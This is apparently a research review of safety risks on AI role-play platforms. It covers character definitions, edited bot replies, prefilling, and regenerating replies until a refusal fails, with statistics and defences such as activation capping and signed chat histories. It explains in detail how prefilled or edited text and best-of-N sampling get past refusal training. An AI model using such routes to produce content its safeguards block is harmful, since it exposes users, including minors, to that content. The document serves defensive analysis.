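Another approach is to train characters to refuse in their own voice. *RoleBreak* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this, though it covers models that lose their character rather than models that produce harmful text. Developers had already trained role-play models to decline questions that their characters couldn't answer. One model playing Beethoven declined a question about computer programming but gave a modern explanation of plate tectonics, a subject its refusal examples hadn't covered.

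Across 1,013 questions, three training methods of this kind reduced how often Llama 3 8B broke character from 59% to between 40% and 54%. The replies also answered the questions slightly less well, and the stories became less coherent. Tang and colleagues therefore proposed adding narration that reconciles the question with the character, so that the story can continue. This suits a user who asks Beethoven about electronic music, but is less suitable for a forbidden request, where the platform may need to prevent the story from continuing. The Beethoven example suggests that in-character refusals of harmful requests would also need training examples from many subjects.

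### Safety-trained models play villains badly

If personas weaken refusals so much, one might expect language models to make excellent villains. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found that they don't. The researchers selected 800 characters, mostly from novels, with 200 at each of four moral levels. They gave models a character's profile and a scene, and told them to perform as an expert actor. Another language model listed the places where a portrayal contradicted the character's traits and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

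S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of those ratings, D_m is the highest one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks six times, with one contradiction rated 3 and another rated 1, would score 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

Averaged over the models, the score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop comes between the second and third groups, so models struggle to portray selfishness as well as outright malice. They did worst with traits such as hypocrisy and deceit, and often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene where two cunning fantasy rulers try to outmanoeuvre each other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match, while GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, wrote a tense battle of wits.

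Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. Their explanation is plausible and fits the low scores of Anthropic's Claude models. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored lowest of all on villains, and Yi and colleagues don't show that it had more safety training than the others. A direct test would compare the same model before and after safety training.

This finding doesn't contradict the weaker refusals that Zhao and colleagues measured, because Yi and colleagues scored how well a model portrays a character, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted how often a model declines a harmful request. A model can play a poisoner unconvincingly and still give real information about poisons. The models also differed, since Yi and colleagues tested general assistants and Zhao and colleagues tested small models that they had fine-tuned for particular characters.

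The two findings suggest that platforms face a trade-off between convincing villains and reliable refusals. Users want convincing villains, and the obvious way to improve weak ones is more role-play training. But among the characters that Zhao and colleagues trained, this training weakened refusals most in the villains. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to make characters more faithful to their profiles, warns that improving immoral characters also makes them easier to misuse.

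### Checking definitions before and during the chat

A platform can screen a character definition when the creator saves it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of how people use Character.AI, confirmed that the site's creation page has a basic keyword filter against slurs and profanity. But the researchers also found a character described as a paedophile, which they reported to the company, and they concluded that the site applies the filter inconsistently.

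Even a reliable keyword filter would miss most character definitions that weaken a model's refusals. A description of somebody who despises rules, for example, contains no banned words. A classifier based on meaning could detect that description, but it would have to distinguish it from the abusive boyfriends and mafia bosses of ordinary fan fiction. It would still miss a definition that contains one part of a harmful request whose other parts appear elsewhere.

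The alternative is to screen the definition again together with the chat. The closest published method, in *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), looks for risky combinations of a character and a user's question. A villain alone doesn't trigger it, and neither does a harmless question to him. When the combination looks risky, the method shifts the model's priorities from faithful role-play towards safety. *The Rise of Darkness* reports large safety gains without a loss of role-play quality. However, the method adjusts how the model replies rather than blocking text, so these results don't show how well a separate filter would work if it read the definition alongside each message.

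Repeated screening can also allow for any change of model since the creator saved the definition.

### Keeping the model close to its assistant persona

Another defence uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a measurable difference in activations between a model acting as its usual assistant self and the same model playing somebody else. Their method has four steps.

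1. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and had the model answer 240 questions under five versions of each role's instructions. After discarding answers in which the model didn't take on the role, they averaged the activations for each role.
2. They did the same for the model's ordinary assistant answers. Subtracting the average of all the roles from the assistant's average gave a direction, v, which they call the assistant axis.
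3. For any new text, they multiplied the activations h by v, number by number, and added up the results. This sum, ⟨h, v⟩, measures how assistant-like the model currently is.
4. They chose a minimum value τ, and whenever the model fell below it they pushed the activations back up to it.

The last step, which they call activation capping, uses the formula

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If v has length 1 and τ is 5, a model value of 7 gives a minimum of 0, and nothing changes. A value of 3 gives a minimum of −2, so the formula adds 2v and the value rises to 5. Lu and colleagues set τ at about the level of a typical assistant answer and applied the cap to every token, at 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

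Capping reduced harmful replies to the extreme personas by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Because the reduction is relative to original rates of 65% to 89%, roughly 26% to 35% of replies would still be harmful. Lu and colleagues chose the best layers and cap using these same measures, so the result may be somewhat weaker on new tests.

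Those benchmarks don't measure whether capping makes the model worse at playing characters, which is the drawback that matters most to a role-play platform. Capping holds the model near its assistant persona, but users come to the platform for other personas. In one example, capped Qwen still accepted the role of the insider-information dealer but refused the unethical questions or suggested legal alternatives, which is close to ideal. It is unknown whether a capped model could still play a frightening villain.

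Distance from the assistant is also an imprecise predictor of harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B play each of the 275 roles for one turn and then asked a harmful question. Roles further from the assistant tended to give more harmful answers, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, but the two were about equally far from the assistant, so a cap strict enough to restrain the demon would also restrain the angel.

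Some weakened refusals may have little to do with the assistant axis. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) made two small models more compliant by altering their activations, without using a written definition. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of its replies were incoherent or otherwise broken. Removing the compliant persona at one late layer returned the refusal rate to 96.8%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computed that it should refuse, but the persona kept the refusal from reaching the reply. The persona's direction in the model's activations was nearly unrelated to the assistant axis, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A cap on the assistant axis might therefore leave this kind of compliance largely in place.

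Models can also drift without a character definition. Lu and colleagues' models moved away from the assistant persona in simulated conversations about emotional problems and AI consciousness, but stayed close to it during coding. *ContextEcho* (2026), however, found drift in long coding sessions across 23 frontier models from ten organisations, though the amount varied widely between models. A single reminder largely restored the assistant's manner. Reminders are simpler than capping and don't require access to the model's internals, but the study measured the models' manner rather than their refusals. Restoring the assistant's manner would also disrupt the scene on a role-play platform.

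### Definitions that other users inherit

A private definition affects only the person who wrote it, who presumably wanted its effects, but a published definition is added to the context of every chat with the character, even when the user has never read it. New characters on Character.AI are public by default, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance*.

Users can sometimes tell from a character's name that it may behave harmfully. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) notes that Character.AI's catalogue includes characters with names such as "Toxic Girlfriend", and that choosing them could have inflated the harm rates it measured. But when the name gives no hint and the creator hides the definition, a user might see only a charming character and a greeting, while the model is given a definition that describes the character as possessive and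 dismissive of rules. If that user later mentions self-harm, the model's reply depends partly on traits the user never chose. Message-level filters don't help much, because the user has written nothing suspicious.

Deliberate attempts to break the rules may well be more common in private definitions. But a few public characters receive most of the interactions in Lee and Joseph's sample, so correcting one popular definition can change how the model responds to thousands of people.

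## What happens when a user rewrites the bot's own messages?

A character definition describes how a character behaves, whereas an edited message can add an example of that behaviour to the chat. When the model generates its next reply, its input contains the edited message under the character's name in place of the original.

As in the Prompt Poet examples, the context may have no record of the edit. The same can happen when developers access a model through an API. According to Anthropic's developer reference, developers supply the earlier turns of a conversation themselves, each with a role and text. The assistant role marks a turn as the model's, but a developer can put any text in it.

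Suppose the detective from the mystery novel has declined to discuss the suspects, and the user replaces his answer with gossip about the cook. The model is now likely to continue with more gossip, because the script shows the detective gossiping. The edit also removes his refusal, which would have made another refusal more likely. In the simplest setup, no filter checks the new text.

In Li and colleagues' persona tests, harmless sample dialogue made some models much safer. Edited replies could presumably have the opposite effect, although the researchers didn't test this.

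### Editing the last reply and starting the next one

Prefilling means supplying the first words of the model's reply. In Anthropic's interface, if the last message in a request has the assistant role, the model continues from where that message ends. SillyTavern's option to pick a different token and regenerate from there works similarly, since the model has to continue from the words before that point.

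An edited past reply is a finished turn. The user's next message follows it, then a marker that opens the character's new turn, and the model writes a new reply from the beginning. The edit may have made a refusal less likely, but the model can still open with one. Prefilling prevents this by supplying the reply's first words, where refusal training has most of its effect.

### How refusal training came to depend on the first few words

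The main evidence for this comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, small open models from Meta and Google, with the base versions, which had received no refusal training. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers. At each token of an answer, they measured how far the two versions disagreed about what should come next, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

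D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)).

Here p(v) is the chat model's probability for a possible next token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The divergence is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities. In an invented example with only two options, if the chat model declines with probability 0.99 and the base model with probability 0.2, the divergence is about 1.5. If the probabilities later in the answer are 0.25 and 0.2, it is less than 0.01.

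Qi and colleagues found that, in both pairs of models, the chat model diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model did.

A second experiment shows why such a small change can make a model look safe. The researchers gave the base models the opening words of an apologetic refusal and let them continue. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These models had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to comply. Refusal training can therefore succeed on the usual tests just by making a few opening phrases very likely. About 96% of the chat models' replies to the harmful instructions began with one of these phrases.

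The probability of a whole harmful answer h to a request x is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂… | x, h₁),

the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the model gives the answer about once in 1,100 attempts. But if somebody else writes the first token, only the second factor counts, and the probability is 0.9.

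Training makes this outcome likely. People who write training examples naturally refuse at the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. In later training, developers score the model's own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice at stopping there. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that developers also penalise large departures from the original model's probabilities to keep the model useful, which favours changing the probabilities of only a few influential tokens.

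### A training fix, and what it costs

Qi and colleagues proposed giving the model the practice it lacks. They wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. In half of the cases the model learned to refuse straight after the request. In the other half it learned to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k anywhere from 1 to 100. The training minimised

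α · E[−log π(r | x, h₁…ₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)],

where E is an average over examples. The first term rewards the model for refusing, even in the middle of an answer. The second rewards it for giving its original answers y′ to ordinary instructions x′, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The researchers set α, the weight on refusing, to 0.2.

The table shows how often Llama 2 7B's chat version gave a harmful reply, as judged by GPT-4, when the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer.

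| Tokens supplied | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The original model gave almost no harmful replies without any supplied text, so the five supplied tokens caused most of the harmful replies. The extra training reduced general quality only slightly. A judge preferred the original model's answers to an older reference model's 51.8% of the time, and preferred the retrained model's answers to the reference model's 49.5% of the time.

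Before adopting this training, a role-play platform would need to test how often the model interrupts fiction, which tests on general instructions don't measure. The training examples teach a model to break off mid-sentence and refuse, and a villain's speech in a thriller can look a lot like the start of a harmful answer.

### Whether newer models resist

More recent models still had this weakness in late 2025. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied models with between a few dozen and a few thousand tokens of harmful answers. With 25 tokens, refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

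They also tested the training fix against much longer text. The next table shows results for Gemma 2 9B with 500 supplied tokens, across four collections of harmful requests. The last two columns show how often each method wrongly refused harmless questions on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Refused or blocked after 500 tokens | Wrong refusals, MMLU | Wrong refusals, XSTest |
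|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 1.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Training on mid-answer refusals | 47.0% to 61.3% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model if its reply was harmful | 95.0% to 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate filter | 91.0% to 94.9% | 13.2% | 1.3% |

Qi and colleagues used at most 100 tokens of harmful text in training, which may explain why the protection is weaker at 500 tokens. For the two rows without a separate check, the researchers searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases. A reply that turned harmless without using one of these phrases would count as a failure, so those figures may be too low. Llama Guard's task was fairly easy, because it received the request with 500 tokens of openly harmful text.

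Zhang, Estornell and colleagues then found a way to recover the refusals without retraining. During refusal training, a model repeatedly makes the decision to refuse or comply right after the marker that opens its turn, so they inserted that marker again in the middle of a reply. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the system copies the unfinished reply, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system stops the reply and returns the refusal; otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original reply. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 again refused more than 95% of the time after 500 harmful tokens.

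A second version skips the extra writing and instead applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the inserted marker to decide whether the reply is harmful. It stopped close to 100% of harmful answers on all the open models tested, at lengths of up to 2,500 tokens, and the researchers report few wrong refusals. Their harmless tests are mostly maths, coding and factual questions, so they give little evidence of how often it would wrongly refuse dark fiction.

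This result suggests that refusal training should work better after a user edits a finished reply than after a prefill of the same text, because the service still adds the marker to start the character's next turn. This is an inference from experiments on unfinished replies. A long chat with many edited turns might weaken refusals in other ways, as the gradual attacks in MT-JailBench did with typed messages alone.

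Results from 2026 show some progress. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that prefilling still reliably produced harmful output from recent open models, although their internal safeguards were stronger than those of earlier generations. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to write an assessment of the conversation, then commit to a decision, then reply. This spreads the effect of the training over the assessment instead of concentrating it in the first few tokens of a refusal. But overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe to match. The method therefore protects best where users can't edit the assessment or the decision.

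Anthropic has removed prefilling, which let a user write the start of Claude's next reply, from its newer models, starting with the Claude 4.6 generation. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1, a request with a prefilled reply returns an error, as it did on Fable 5. The guide advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt (the operator's text at the top of the context) instead. It lists this among other changes to how developers configure the model, which isn't evidence that Anthropic made the change to stop jailbreaks. The error doesn't prevent a developer from sending earlier assistant turns that Claude never wrote.

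### The "edited" label and the dispute over who wrote what

Character.AI let users edit its bots' replies and labeled the rewritten ones "edited", according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, an NPR report on a case that two Texas families brought against the company in December 2024. That month, the company stopped minors from editing bots' replies. The press article *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* describes editing as a way for users to add content that the service might otherwise block.

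A label marking edited messages can matter in court. The Texas families alleged that Character.AI's bots had encouraged self-harm and expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The case against the company would have been much weaker if a teenager had written those lines himself. The families' lawyers said none of the chat logs cited in the suit had been edited, according to Michigan Public.

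Character.AI has made the opposite claim in another case. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with its chatbots, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that in "a number of instances" the user had rewritten the character's replies to make them explicit, and that the most sexually graphic replies were the user's work (*Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*).

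Garcia disagrees, and her written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee (Garcia, 2025) includes examples of sexually explicit messages that she says her son received from the chatbots. The two accounts may partly concern different messages, since Ruoti commented only on the most graphic ones and did not say who wrote the rest. Ruoti also addressed only sexual content, whereas the lawsuit alleged that a chatbot had encouraged the boy to take his own life.

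No trial tested either account. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case after the parties reached an agreement and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Legal Reader lists it as one of five closely related cases that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, with filings in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York.

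Knowing whether the user or the model wrote a line would not always establish who was responsible for it. An unedited reply may be explicit only because the user rewrote the three replies before it, or a user may rewrite one reply in a scene that the model had already made sexual. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the original and edited text of each reply, the time of each change and the context that the model received. An "edited" label on a screenshot shows none of this. The company may hold all of these records, but it is also a party to the dispute.

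### Keeping and signing the history

If a service keeps the chat on its own server and accepts only new messages from the user's device, a user who tampers with the app can't submit a fake history. The server can also store the original reply beside the edited one, which would help with disputes like Garcia's. But if the service lets users edit replies, it still has to send the edited text to the model, even when it has stored the original.

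A role-play platform that buys access to another company's model typically sends the whole conversation with each request instead of relying on a history stored on that company's servers. The company can't tell whether an earlier assistant turn is genuine unless something in the request proves it.

A cryptographic signature can supply that proof. In a simple version, the company computes a short code

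s = F(K, c, m)

from a secret key K, the conversation so far c and the model's new reply m, and sends it out with the reply. When the conversation comes back, the company computes the code again. If anybody has changed even one character of c or m, the codes won't match, and nobody without K can produce a valid code for the altered text. Because c is included, this also reveals deleted messages, which a label on each surviving message would miss.

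Anthropic now does something close to this for part of Claude's output. Before it answers, Claude may write out reasoning, which the company returns to developers in encrypted blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before each block have changed since Claude produced it. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1 and three other models. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, editing, reordering or deleting any earlier message invalidates the later blocks.

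Anthropic's system is meant to stop people from tricking Claude into revealing its reasoning so that they can train rival models on it, rather than to prevent jailbreaks. Developers may still edit the conversation if they let the service drop the affected reasoning, and Claude then answers from the edited text without it. The system shows that signing conversation history is practical at a large scale but inconvenient. Ordinary software often shortens old messages or inserts reminders, so Anthropic had to provide other ways to do both.

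Even a strict check would show only that the model wrote the text. A model can write harmful replies on its own, and a user can put a forbidden idea in a new message instead of editing it into a reply.

### Checking edits and telling the model about them

Running the output filter again after every edit would catch openly forbidden text that a user pastes into the character's messages, but not edits that break no rule by themselves, such as a detective character's gossip about a cook. A filter that reads the whole chat could catch more, but it would have to reread everything after the edited message, because the edit can change the meaning of all the later text.

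The service could also mark each edited line so the model can tell which text the user wrote. Developers could then train the model to treat marked lines as the user's suggestions rather than its own earlier decisions. The mark alone might do little, since a model that hasn't been trained to use it may continue the scene anyway.

Role-play makes this harder because the model is supposed to follow text it didn't write. A creator writes the greeting and example dialogue in the character's voice to shape how the model behaves, and most user edits should shape it too. If a user changes the detective's hometown from Leeds to York, the model should treat York as his hometown from then on. Developers would have to teach the model to accept the user's version of the story while deciding for itself whether to refuse, and the experiments above don't test that combination.

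### What writers lose without editing

A platform can also remove the edit button for some or all users. Of these options, this is the only one that stops every edit made through the app, but it also removes the quickest way to repair a story. With an edit, a writer can correct a name or cut a paragraph in which the bot speaks for the user, and the mistake doesn't return in later replies. Typing a correction instead interrupts the scene and leaves the original error in the context.

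Prefilling also had ordinary uses. An older guide from Anthropic recommended it for skipping introductions, enforcing a format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. For example, a writer could supply the first few words of a gruff captain's reply to keep him in character. System prompt instructions can achieve some of the same effects, but with less control over the exact wording.

Removing the edit feature has little effect on people who run the software themselves. SillyTavern users control their own chat history, and anyone who also runs an open model at home controls every token it reads. Server-side records, signatures and repeated filtering don't apply unless that person installs them. Refusal training is then the only safeguard, and prefilling attacks it directly. However, a SillyTavern user who connects to one of Anthropic's newer models still gets an error when prefilling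 a reply.

On a platform without an edit button, a writer can still fix a wrong name by asking for new replies until the bot gets it right.

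## How much do regenerated alternatives add, alone and combined with the rest?

The regenerate button lets a user fix mistakes such as a wrong name, but it also gives them repeated chances to get a reply the model usually refuses to write. Because replies are partly random, a model that refuses nearly every time will occasionally comply, and the user chooses which reply stays in the chat.

### The chance of at least one failure

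In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures give other tokens more of a chance.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of outcome (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) over the 20 attempts. At a temperature of 1.0, five attempts produced different outcomes for 13% to 24% of requests. Even at 0, the figure was 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in hardware calculations and to inconsistent scoring by the judge. A changed outcome may mean only that a refusal became a partial answer, so these figures don't show how often repetition leads to full compliance. Outcomes were least stable for requests for copyrighted text and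 most stable for requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that refusals are least consistent where it is unclear what counts as harmful, which is often the case in dark fiction.

Let p be the probability that a single reply breaks the rules. If k replies are independent, the probability that none of them breaks the rules is (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one does therefore has the same form as the chance of a wrong flag in a long chat:

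1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 1% and the user draws 30 replies, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

It is reasonable to treat swipes as independent, because each one starts from the same context. Once the user picks a reply and continues, the assumption is no longer reasonable, because the context has changed and p may have too.

The same arithmetic applies to users who aren't seeking forbidden content. If 1% of replies contain something they would rather not read, someone who regenerates a reply 30 times in search of better prose has a 26% chance of seeing at least one such reply, though they can swipe it away.

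### Why an average rate misleads

The formula gives too high a figure if p is an average over requests that the model fails on at different rates. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of failing per reply on 90% of requests, and a 10% chance on the rest. The average is 1.09%, and the formula turns that into a 28% chance of at least one failure in 30 replies. The correct method is to apply the formula to each group separately and then average the results, weighted by group size. This gives 3% for the first group and 96% for the second, or about 12% overall.

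The average overstates the risk here because nearly all the easy requests have succeeded at least once after 30 replies, and further swipes help only with the hard ones. In this example, the overall figure would reach 28% after more than 220 replies rather than 30.

This also explains a pattern that puzzled researchers. Hughes and colleagues' *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that success rates against several leading models kept rising as the number of attempts grew. The rise followed a power law,

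−log S(k) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ,

where S(k) is the average success rate after k attempts and a and b are constants for each model. When S(k) is close to 1, the left side is roughly the share of requests that haven't succeeded yet. For any single request the chance of having failed every time is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially and therefore much faster than a power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed those data, which cover 159 harmful requests, and showed that both patterns hold at once. The chance that any one request still fails falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average depends increasingly on the few requests with a tiny p. For example, if p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)ᵏ is 1/(k + 1), so 10% of requests have still not succeeded after 9 attempts, and 1%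 after 99. If every request had a p of 50%, only 0.2% would remain after 9. Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a power law with exponent b appears only if the number of requests near p = 0 varies as pᵇ⁻¹. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law because every request succeeded within the available attempts, which left no hard requests to slow the average's fall.

Estimating each request's p from only a few replies creates the opposite error. A request with a p of 2% will show no successes in ten attempts 82% of the time. A tester would then estimate its p as zero, although at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 64% of the time.

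Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how large this error can be. In one test on GPT-4.1 mini, ten attempts per request led the simple method to predict that 71% of requests would succeed within 50 attempts. The real figure was 93%. Their own method treats the values of p as a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. It fits those numbers to the early results and projects forward from the success rate after n attempts, S(n):

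S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)ᵅ.

For example, if 40% of requests have succeeded after 10 attempts and α is 0.5, the share that still hasn't succeeded after 40 attempts is 60% × √(10/40), or 30%. In the GPT-4.1 mini test, this method predicted 93%.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. One attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another with a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Similarly, when a platform compares two models or two character definitions, the one that looks safer on first replies may be riskier for people who regenerate replies.

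### Resampling the same message

Most of these attacks change the wording of the request with each new attempt, whereas a swipe generates a new reply to the same wording. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested almost the same thing in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sent 160 unaltered requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B and drew 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, a judge counted at least one reply as a success. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% with one reply each, and 88% for the best of the 17 jailbreak methods they tried on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repeating the unaltered requests did about as well as the best jailbreak method.

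The 83% is a poor guide to current role-play platforms, though. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the researchers used a very high temperature of 2.0. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that many of the 160 requests aren't harmful by any sensible standard. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

In a second experiment, which is more useful to a platform, they varied the temperature and other sampling settings for 100 requests and drew 49 replies at each setting. The success rate of a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from a practically zero chance per reply to a small one, and over 49 draws a small chance per reply becomes a large chance of at least one success. A service that raised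 the temperature to get livelier prose could therefore pass a safety test based on single replies and still become easier to jailbreak by regenerating replies.

Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless replies harmful, then 50 harmless replies to one request will include at least one false success 39% of the time. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested how consistent such judges are by having versions of Llama Guard score attacks up to ten times. Counting a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful" lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and the drop disappeared when they turned off the judge's randomness. The test set was very small, and ten unanimous verdicts is a strict standard, since a judge that recognises a harmful reply 98% of the time would still fail it in 18% of cases. But any success rate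 that counts the best of many replies, as scored by one noisy judge, is probably somewhat inflated.

Monteuuis and colleagues also object that many published jailbreaks work only some of the time when repeated. That matters for comparing attacks, but it does little to protect a platform with a regenerate button, because a user who can keep regenerating replies needs only one success.

### Choosing a reply steers the chat

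Swiping gives the user extra chances at one reply. It also lets them steer the chat by selection alone, because the chosen reply enters the context and influences later replies.

If one in ten replies from the detective in the mystery novel contains a small hint about the culprit, the chance of five hinting replies in a row without swiping is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A user who can look at ten replies per turn, and always picks one with a hint when there is one, has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of finding a hint on each turn and about a 12% chance of finding one five turns in a row. That takes at most 50 replies.

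This calculation assumes the detective's habits never change. They probably do change, because a script full of hints makes another hint more likely, much as an edited reply does. MT-JailBench didn't measure this kind of selection among replies to an unchanged message.

Selection is hard to detect with a message-level filter, because the user may have typed only "go on" and each hint is mild enough to pass by itself. A record of who wrote each line doesn't help much either, since it would correctly show that the model wrote them all. An investigator would also need to know how many replies the user rejected and what was in them. In a dispute like the one over Sewell Setzer's chats, the user's choices could therefore have shaped much of the transcript even if no messages were edited.

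Most selection among regenerated replies is harmless, and some makes chats safer. A user can also use it to steer a romance away from a possessive partner or remove a sexual remark before it influences the next scene.

### How alternatives combine with definitions and edits

Character definitions and edited messages can raise p, the chance that any one reply breaks the rules. Regenerated alternatives raise k, the number of replies. The table uses invented values of p and k to show the chance that at least one reply breaks the rules.

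| Chance per reply (p) | 1 reply | 10 replies | 30 replies | 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

If p is the chance that a single reply is a successful jailbreak, raising p from 0.1% to 1% raises the chance of at least one success in 30 replies from 3% to 26%. With p at 0.1%, a user would need about 300 replies to reach 26%. As long as the chance of at least one success is small, it is close to k × p, where k is the number of replies, so a tenfold increase in p has about the same effect as ten times as many replies. Once p is high, regenerating replies adds little because the first few are usually enough.

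Selection can be added by letting p change from turn to turn. If the user draws kₜ replies on turn t, each with probability pₜ, the total is

1 − (1 − p₁)ᵏ¹ × (1 − p₂)ᵏ² × … × (1 − pₙ)ᵏⁿ.

Suppose the user draws ten replies on each of three turns, and the user's choices raise p from 0.1% on the first turn to 0.5% on the second and 2% on the third. The chance of at least one success is then 23%, compared with 3% for thirty replies at the starting value.

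The table's figures are calculated from a model, not measured. The persona experiments support the idea that a definition can raise p, but they report averages over many requests, and the formula needs a value of p for each request. A definition might greatly raise p for requests that were already easy and do nothing for the rest, in which case 30 replies would add much less than the table suggests. Some characters also lower p. Testing the model would require varying the definition, the edits and the number of replies together and recording the outcome for each request separately.

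### How much of multi-turn success is retrying?

If repetition is this effective, it might explain a good part of the success of automated multi-turn attacks, which often try again after a refusal. MT-JailBench gives some support for this. When Zhang and colleagues limited attackers to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts, the success rates of three of the five attacks fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. The other two changed by at most 8 points, and one of them, Crescendo, did slightly better on three of the four models.

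The three attacks that lost most are designed to back up or start over when a conversation fails, so retrying accounts for a large share of their reported success but hardly any of Crescendo's. In another test, Zhang and colleagues reran whole attacks and counted a request as successful if any run succeeded. Rerunning one fixed strategy with random variation eventually did about as well as working through a list of different strategies. Much of the benefit of variety may therefore come from making more attempts.

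The 12 to 36 points don't isolate the effect of retrying, because the smaller budget also shortened the conversations and even the restricted attackers could retry each turn three times. The retries also differ from swipes, because the attacking program revised its message before trying again. With a swipe, the message stays the same and only chance changes the reply, so a swipe probably adds less per attempt than a revised message, though it takes the user much less effort.

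### Filtering and counting alternatives

A platform that runs an output filter needs to run it on every alternative, since checking the first reply doesn't show whether the tenth is forbidden. If each reply has a chance p of being forbidden and the filter misses a fraction m of forbidden replies, the chance that a given reply is forbidden and gets through is p × m. With p at 1% and m at 10%, that is 0.1%, and the chance of seeing at least one forbidden reply in 30 falls from 26% to 3%.

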